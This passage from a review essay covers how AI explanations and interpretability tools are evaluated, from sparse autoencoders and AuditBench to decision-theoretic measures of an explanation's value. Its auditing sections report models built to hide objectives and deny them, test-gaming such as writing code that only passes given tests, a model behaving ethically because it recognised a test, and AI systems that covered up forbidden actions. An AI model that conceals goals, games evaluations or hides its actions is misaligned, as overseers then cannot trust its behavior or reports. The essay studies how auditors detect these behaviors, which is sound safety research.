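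Jørgensen and Hansen also found that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering, although an earlier study had suggested otherwise. Someone who has to read the features may still want as few as possible. If so, a sparsity score may matter much less for controlling a model than for interpreting it.

### Looking for hidden behavior

An auditor needs to find a problem without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams look for it. Three succeeded. This is encouraging evidence that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to show how much each tool they used contributed. The same people also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

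Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could run the test thousands of times. They made copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's geopolitical interests or opposing AI regulation. They taught each behavior with either example conversations or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behavior, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

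The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it had one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
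|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Has the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | Has the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Supplies the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Petri | Provides records of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

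The helper is another language model that writes a varied set of inputs. Without it, text completion, user sampling and prefilling were no better than ordinary chat. The three best tools don't require access to the model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

One exception was a model trained to oppose AI regulation, on which the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent started asking about AI policy. But on the same model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that used a helper, and in 14 with activation oracles, which describe activations in words.

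A tool's value also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The auditor and the purpose were the same in both cases, so even a criterion designed for auditing may rank tools differently for different models.

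### Accurate clues the agent didn't use

Before the main tests, Sheshadri and colleagues improved their tools using a quicker check of whether the tools' output contained useful information about the hidden behavior. Tools that did well on this check didn't always help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Simplified tasks in experiments with people fail in a similar way.

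In one case, the hidden behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for the cheating. Data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study made a similar mistake with the spike at age 38.

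Tools can also distract. Models under honesty steering often admitted to bad behaviors they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Counting confessions would have made the tool look more effective than it was.

The benchmark's measure of success is generous, since an auditor at a company would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right. The hidden behaviors may also have been easier to find than problems that arise during ordinary training, because the researchers added each one deliberately. Finally, the auditor was an AI agent, and a person or a more capable agent might have followed up the programming clue.

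### Explanations in ordinary language

Clues in a model's activations could be easier to use if they were written as sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

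Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody can check the descriptions directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. The researchers therefore treat a description as good if the second copy of the model can rebuild the activation from it. This criterion is also context-free, and a description could in principle meet it with wording that helps the model rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader.

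Even so, the criterion did better here than one might expect. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with the tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model recognized it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

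This favors general criteria. A reconstruction score is a poor guide to the usefulness of numbered features, but may be a better one when readable text replaces them. However, the evidence comes from the people who built the tool, and the benchmark again measured agents' success.

### Judging interpretability by actions

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability by whether it leads to useful decisions outside interpretability research. By an action, they mean something a person does because of a finding and would not have done otherwise. They rate work on two dimensions:

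- Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action. "This could inform safety research" scores low, and an exact procedure for changing a model scores high.
- Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works.

They want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting, and they call comparing them only with other interpretability methods "grading on a curve". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, make this narrower comparison for a tool that reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. They report, as an early result, that it reveals intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than two similar tools. This helps someone choose among the three, but not decide whether to use any of them.

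Orgad and colleagues judge a method by different standards depending on what it is used for. If it is used to change a model, they ask whether it beats the alternatives and leaves other abilities intact. If it is used to help users, they ask whether people do their tasks better. They also expect different audiences to need different outputs, such as explanations of errors for engineers and summaries of the whole system for auditors. This is close to the strong claim, but they argue for it from examples and don't test whether the recommended outputs work best. The AuditBench agent, however, did best with large collections of raw answers, perhaps because searching for an unknown behavior differs from checking compliance.

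A useful action doesn't prove that the explanation behind it is true. Amplifying a feature might improve a model's answers even if the feature's label is wrong. Orgad and colleagues therefore include a form of faithfulness among their criteria. For example, if researchers believe they have found the part of a model that compares two items when sorting a list, changing that part should swap the items and leave unrelated behavior unchanged.

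### The pragmatic program

Nanda and colleagues propose starting from a real goal and choosing a measurable task that tracks progress toward it, instead of using reconstruction scores. They would reject a task if success on it wouldn't convince them they were closer to the goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new tools only if those fail.

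The main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior in the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

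The finding was valuable because it showed that a perfect score was misleading. It doesn't give an exact rate of misbehavior in normal use, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and could have affected the model in other ways. Nanda and colleagues use the finding to argue for partial but useful understanding, since it didn't require a complete account of how the model works.

### The case for basic understanding

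Nobody can reliably predict which discoveries will become useful. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research on these grounds. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post makes the same argument, noting that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted, before developing their theories, how people would use them. Requiring every project to show a use within a few years might have excluded their work.

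In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory that stores keys and values. They recommended no action, but other researchers later used the idea to edit facts in models. Orgad and colleagues also credit research on induction heads, a mechanism that helps models learn from examples in a prompt, with influencing the design of a newer type of model called Mamba.

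Successes like these are easier to remember than research that led nowhere, so they don't show how often curiosity leads to useful results. By contrast, the time Google DeepMind's team spent improving its autoencoders' scores is a cautionary example.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work is essential and doesn't have to be useful immediately. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods presented as helping particular people, not research on model internals aimed at scientific understanding. Nanda and colleagues also accept curiosity-driven projects, but recommend a time limit and a practical task at the end to check the results.

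There is still disagreement about how to check basic research before anyone has a use for it. One reasonable test is whether an account of a model correctly predicts what happens when researchers change the model or give it unfamiliar inputs. This test doesn't depend on context, and it suits basic research better than a user study would because no particular user needs the explanation yet. A company that sells the same account as an aid to auditors would still have to show that it helps them.

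Cammarata's essay is a current example of why basic research matters. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for an influential early image model, and that researchers can study networks directly without first untangling them. He reports that in later models with improved designs, 99–100% of neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the early model. If he is right, researchers built sparse autoencoders to solve a much smaller problem than they thought, and steering tests alone might never have revealed that.

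### What laboratories now use interpretability for

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to completely understand the mechanisms of neural networks. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), the team moved substantially over the previous year toward research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalize.

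One priority is monitoring models for problems. Developers often do this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that read a model's internal activity could reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

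Another priority is investigating incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why, because a model that deliberately deceived its developers calls for a different response from one that was confused. A faithful account of the cause matters more here than in steering, where a developer can judge the result directly.

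Sparse autoencoders still have a role in this work. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of one of Anthropic's reports on its models, describes a system that flags training transcripts in which a feature is unusually active. One feature, labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active when a model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. Because its threshold is the 99th percentile, the system will flag some transcripts even if nothing is wrong. The flags therefore help people choose which transcripts to read but don't prove misbehavior, and a feature can be useful for this even if its label is imprecise.

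Commercial interest in the field is also growing. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. These talks show that OpenAI expects the research to be valuable, but they don't show which tools help its engineers.

### Few studies of outside users

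Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers testing tools they or close colleagues developed. AuditBench measured an AI agent's performance, and steering benchmarks measure a model's output. The audit by Marks and colleagues is unusual because it tested whether people could reach a correct conclusion. Experiments on written explanations from language models have involved more people, but most were students or online workers judging answers, not developers looking for faults.

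van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products with language models, including tools for healthcare, law and education. They asked about testing in general, not interpretability. Many of the interviewees' problems would nevertheless be familiar to an auditor. They could collect evidence that a product was failing but often couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, the system that retrieved documents or the model itself, so they didn't know what to fix.

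An explanation that separated these causes would be useful to them even if it revealed little about individual features. But most of the interviewees use models through another company's online service, and most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights and activations. So developers who build on these models usually can't try the methods, and researchers know little about whether the methods would help them.

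## Measuring an explanation's value for a stated decision

Nanda and colleagues recommend testing explanations on practical tasks, but the cause of a disappointing result can be unclear. The explanation may be poor, people may have used it badly, or the task may have left little room for any explanation to help. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) separate these possibilities using decision theory, the mathematical study of choices under uncertainty.

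### The parts of a decision

Before researchers can calculate what an explanation is worth, they have to specify:

- the actions a person can choose from
- the possible states of the world, one of which is true but unknown when the person chooses
- the payoff for each combination of action and state
- the probability of each state before the person has any information about the case
- the information the person gets, and how often it occurs with each state.

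Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to biopsy a patient whose chance of disease is 0.3. The payoffs follow an example in the paper.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With no other information, a biopsy pays 0.3 on average and no biopsy pays 0.5, so the best choice is never to do one.

Now suppose the doctor also gets a signal. It is high for 25% of patients, whose chance of disease is 0.9, and low for the rest, whose chance is 0.1. A biopsy pays 0.9 on average when the signal is high, and skipping it pays 0.5 when the signal is low. The best average payoff is therefore

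$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

and the signal is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Knowing for certain who had the disease would raise the payoff to 0.65, so the signal provides two-thirds of the greatest possible gain.

In general, if *u(a,s)* is the payoff for action *a* in state *s*, the best expected payoffs without and with a signal *V* are

$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}_s[u(a,s)], \qquad R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}_s[u(a,s) \mid V=v]\Bigr]$$

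and the signal's value is the difference between them. The order of the operations matters. Without the signal, one action has to do for every patient, whereas with it the doctor can choose the best action for each result.

### Why an ideal reasoner doesn't need explanations

Suppose the signal is a faint shadow on a chest X-ray. A model predicts the disease from the X-ray, and an explanation method produces a heatmap. Guo and colleagues prove that the heatmap is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has the X-ray and the prediction:

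$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

Here *X* is the input, *Ŷ* the prediction and *Z* the explanation. The proof uses a theorem by David Blackwell, which implies that processing information can't make it more useful for any decision. The heatmap is computed from information the reasoner already has, so it can't add facts about the patient. For the same reason, the prediction adds no facts if the reasoner has all the inputs the model used.

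A heatmap can only help a doctor who makes imperfect use of the X-ray. An ideal reasoner would know how likely disease is for every possible X-ray, but no doctor does. Guo and colleagues describe two ways a heatmap could help. A doctor might overlook part of the image, and the heatmap could draw attention to it. Or a doctor might judge the risk correctly but choose badly under time pressure, and could use the heatmap to check whether to trust the model's prediction.

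Someone who knows nothing about X-rays or the model's record has no basis for judging the prediction or the heatmap. They would need something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is right. Fok and Weld argued that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the answer. Guo and colleagues think other explanations can help too, if readers already know something about how the features relate to the outcome.

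The proof covers only explanations computed from information the reader already has. The refused applicant didn't know that the bank had recorded their income wrongly, so an explanation that revealed the error would be valuable even to an ideal reasoner. An auditor may also lack information. Two language models can give the same answer to a prompt while their internal activity differs, so a tool that reads this activity could help even an ideal auditor work out which model they are examining.

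### Three values

Guo and colleagues define three values and recommend estimating them in this order:

- The theoretical value is how much an ideal reasoner gains from the inputs, compared with knowing only how common each state is.
- The human-complementary value is how much an ideal reasoner who can already see people's decisions would gain from also seeing the inputs.
- The behavioral value is how much better people actually do with the explanation than without it, which requires an experiment.

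In the biopsy example, the theoretical value is 0.1 for every explanation method, because it depends only on the decision and the available inputs. If this value is close to zero, researchers should find another task before they recruit participants.

Suppose a doctor notices the shadow in 60% of the patients who have one, and orders biopsies only for those patients. They are 15% of all patients, so the average payoff is 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.56. The best possible payoff is 0.6, so the human-complementary value is 0.04. If a heatmap helps the doctor notice 80% of the shadows, the payoff rises to 0.58. The behavioral value is then 0.02, half of the human-complementary value.

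The behavioral value can also be negative. If the heatmap misled the doctor into ordering biopsies for another 5% of patients, none of whom had a shadow, each of these biopsies would lose 0.4 on average, and together they would cancel the gain. The behavioral value can exceed the theoretical value if people start out doing worse than the best fixed choice. For example, a doctor who ordered a biopsy for everyone would average only 0.3.

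In an earlier version of the paper, Guo and colleagues estimated the first two values for pricing homes. Knowing a home's age, number of bedrooms and building material could reduce an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the reasoner already had people's own price estimates, the possible reduction fell to 9 points, because those estimates reflected much of the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the related argument that when AI assists someone, the combined value of the AI's and the person's information is usually what matters, not the value of the AI's information alone.

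### Chest X-rays and a model audit

Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy payoffs to hospital records and chest X-rays from two research datasets, using blood tests to determine which patients had heart dysfunction. The theoretical value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the best payoff without the X-rays. This means explanations could help, but it doesn't show that any did.

They also calculated how much an ideal reasoner could learn from each explanation alone. Similar patients were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all were much less informative than the X-rays. The researchers warn that this ranking may not match how useful the explanations are in practice.

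The figure of 0.12 depends on some artificial choices. The researchers set the payoff for skipping a biopsy at 0.5 for demonstration. They also had to group similar X-rays, because every image is unique and an ideal reasoner could otherwise look perfect by memorizing each patient's result. Grouping discards detail, so a doctor who sees the original image could in principle beat the supposed best score. To estimate the human-complementary value, the researchers used decisions that a set of rules generated from findings in radiology reports, rather than decisions made by doctors.

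The researchers also reanalyzed earlier experiments with people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, even highlighting random words raised people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Better decisions therefore don't prove that people learned anything from an explanation's content.

In the paper's interpretability demonstration, an auditor decided whether to flag a language model as toxic. The researchers trained one model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each prompt, the auditor saw text generated by one of the models, with or without descriptions of up to five sparse autoencoder features, before deciding. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0. The auditor was itself a language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the feature descriptions, so the demonstration shows how to set up such a test, not whether the features would help people.

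A real auditor could also examine many prompts before deciding, and would want to fix the problem. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman suggests a more practical version that tests whether a fix based on the features makes the model less toxic.

### Explanations designed for the decision

The same approach can guide the design of an explanation. SHAP divides a model's prediction among the features. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced ILIV-SHAP, which instead divides up how much the AI's prediction could improve on the person's own decision. In an experiment with online workers, showing ILIV-SHAP alongside ordinary SHAP reduced errors more than showing SHAP alone. This is encouraging, although the people who saw both also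 had more information.

Chen and Talwalkar report a similar result for matching papers to peer reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods led people to make worse decisions. Highlighting passages that were similar in the paper and the reviewer's profile worked better than showing only the model's score. The passages highlighted this way show people what they need to compare, though they don't explain the model.

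### Simulated users

Experiments with people are expensive, so *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes screening explanations with simulated users first. A simulated user is a machine-learning model that does the user's task. Researchers train it on examples of what a user would see, including the explanation, paired with the right answers, and then test it on examples held out from training. If it does better with one explanation than with another, the first contains more usable information for the task.

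The researchers also ran two of their tasks with online workers, 20 for each type of explanation. In one, workers judged whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise the price a model predicted for it. In the other, they judged whether a model's training data contained the fault that caused the spike at age 38 in Kaur and colleagues' study. The table shows accuracy for the workers and the simulated users, whose results come from the versions with the most data.

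| Explanation | Furniture: simulated | Furniture: people | Faulty ages: simulated | Faulty ages: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulated users correctly identified which explanations would help people, and the ranking changed with the task. People did significantly better with LIME than with SHAP or a GAM on the furniture task, and significantly worse with it on the faulty data. This is some of the most direct evidence for the strong claim that different purposes need different criteria. The result also fits the theory, because LIME describes how the output changes near one input, while SHAP compares the output with an average. However, the groups were small, the participants weren't professionals, and the two tasks used different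 data and charts.

Simulated users poorly predict how well people will do. With LIME, the simulated user was almost perfect on the furniture task, but people were right only 69.4% of the time. In pilot studies, many people assumed that a positive importance score for length meant a longer item would cost more. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to ignore small differences between simulated users.

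A false explanation can also score well with a simulated user. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong. A simulated user would quickly learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error, so the system would score very well. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking faithfulness and stability separately.

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, applied the method to the orders from Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud study. Simulated users did no better with LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the model's score alone, which matches the result for the real analysts. But agreement between two null results is weak evidence, especially when the estimates are imprecise. The simulated user's regret without explanations was 9.7% (90% confidence interval 4.7% to 12.7%), so the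 simulation could have missed a large benefit.

In fraud detection, a simulated user can also get good results by copying the model's score and ignoring the explanation. Martin and colleagues checked for this and found that their simulated users weren't relying on the score alone, but they predicted the analysts' individual decisions no better than the score did.

### Reusable study designs

Researchers can also save effort by reusing a study design. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report three designs from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. Using the same design for several explanation methods would make the results easier to compare.

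| Purpose | Task | Participants | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | Correct a model's labels for 20 tumor images, about 3 of them wrong | Medical experts | Accuracy of the experts and of the retrained model |
| Fairness assessment | Look at a hiring tool and answer a questionnaire | Applicants, hiring managers, watchdogs and job center staff | Perceived fairness, satisfaction, understanding and trust |
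| Decision support | Choose which of ten patients gets an intensive care bed | Nurses | Whether they choose the right patient and rely on the AI appropriately |

The triage design has several strengths. Nurses decide alone before they see the AI's ranking, and a control group gets the ranking without an explanation. The AI is right 80% of the time, and researchers report results separately for its correct and incorrect advice.

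But the nurses also need to know how researchers will judge their choices, such as whether admitting the second most urgent patient counts as a near miss or a failure. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can't call a decision flawed unless participants had enough information to work out the best one. The paper examines 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

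The tumor design could cause this problem because it doesn't specify whether researchers should tell participants the model's real accuracy or a set figure such as 95%. With three errors in 20 images, the model is right 85% of the time. An expert who believed the 95% figure would expect one error and might reasonably stop searching after finding it. Researchers could then mistake a sensible response to false information for over-reliance.

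The hiring design is the most likely to mislead, because it mostly measures opinions. Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students trusted a bail model that used race when its explanation left race out, and a hiring tool could get high ratings the same way. Those misleading explanations would have passed many of the fidelity checks that Stumpf and colleagues want to run before showing explanations to people. Task performance seems at least somewhat relevant to auditing, though the seminar's participants considered it irrelevant. Researchers could put a known bias into the hiring model and measure how many people find it, as AuditBench did with hidden behaviors.

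### When nobody knows the payoffs

A hospital may not be able to put a number on the harm of a missed disease, but which explanation is better can depend on that number.

Suppose a busy doctor relies on a short explanation instead of reading the X-ray. Explanation A is the earlier signal, which picks out a quarter of patients, who each have a 90% chance of disease. Explanation B picks out 40% of patients, who definitely don't have the disease, and the others each have a 50% chance of having it. The table shows what each explanation is worth.

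| Payoff for no biopsy | Best choice without an explanation | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No biopsies | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Biopsies for everyone | 0 | 0.04 |

A is more useful than B when skipping a biopsy is fairly safe, because the doctor then needs a good reason to do one, and only A provides it. For the same patients and disease, the ranking reverses if skipping a biopsy is dangerous, since the doctor then needs a good reason not to do one, which only B provides.

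Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest calculating each explanation's value at every level of risk at which someone might switch from one action to the other. If one explanation is at least as informative as another at every level, it is at least as informative for any decision that depends on whether the patient has the disease. Otherwise, as with A and B, someone has to decide which payoffs matter. The paper also proposes using each explanation's lowest value across all levels, but this is zero for both A and B, so it doesn't distinguish them.

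People may also disagree about whose payoffs to use. A bank that wants fewer appeals could assign a high value to an explanation that discourages applicants from contesting a refusal.

### Purposes other than a single decision

Someone may want an explanation to learn, not to make a decision. The framework can cover some of these cases by scoring beliefs instead of actions. For example, researchers could ask doctors for the probability of disease and score their answers with a proper scoring rule, under which people can't expect to score higher by misreporting their beliefs. But this still requires a question with a known answer. Stumpf and colleagues point out that nobody learns whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid, so even the fairness of lending decisions can be hard to check.

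People may deserve some explanations even if those explanations lead to worse results. A reader of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI counselor that accurately predicts a student will regret studying physics because the department treats women badly. If she knew the reason, the student might enroll anyway out of indignation. By the counselor's measure, the explanation would have made her decision worse, but withholding it would have denied her a reason she cared about. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the stated decision leaves out something important.

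### Results that don't transfer and explanations that aren't true

An explanation's value can change a lot between settings, even if people use it in the same way. Suppose a clinic screens the general public, and 5% of patients have the disease. The rates of the shadow among sick people and among healthy people are unchanged, but a patient who has one now has only a 52.5% chance of disease. For that patient, a biopsy is barely better than skipping it, and the signal's value falls from 0.1 to about 0.002. A hospital's result could therefore be almost irrelevant to the clinic. Researchers can recalculate the theoretical value for each setting if they know how common the disease is, but measuring the behavioral value may require a new experiment.

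Under this framework, false explanations that improve decisions also have positive behavioral value. An example would be a made-up reason that persuaded doctors to follow a good model. Researchers can limit this problem by requiring a minimum level of faithfulness before they measure value. They can also measure the explanation's effect on other decisions it is likely to influence. For example, if an auditor later uses a hospital's stored explanations to look for bias, researchers should measure how well the explanations support both the audit and the treatment decision.
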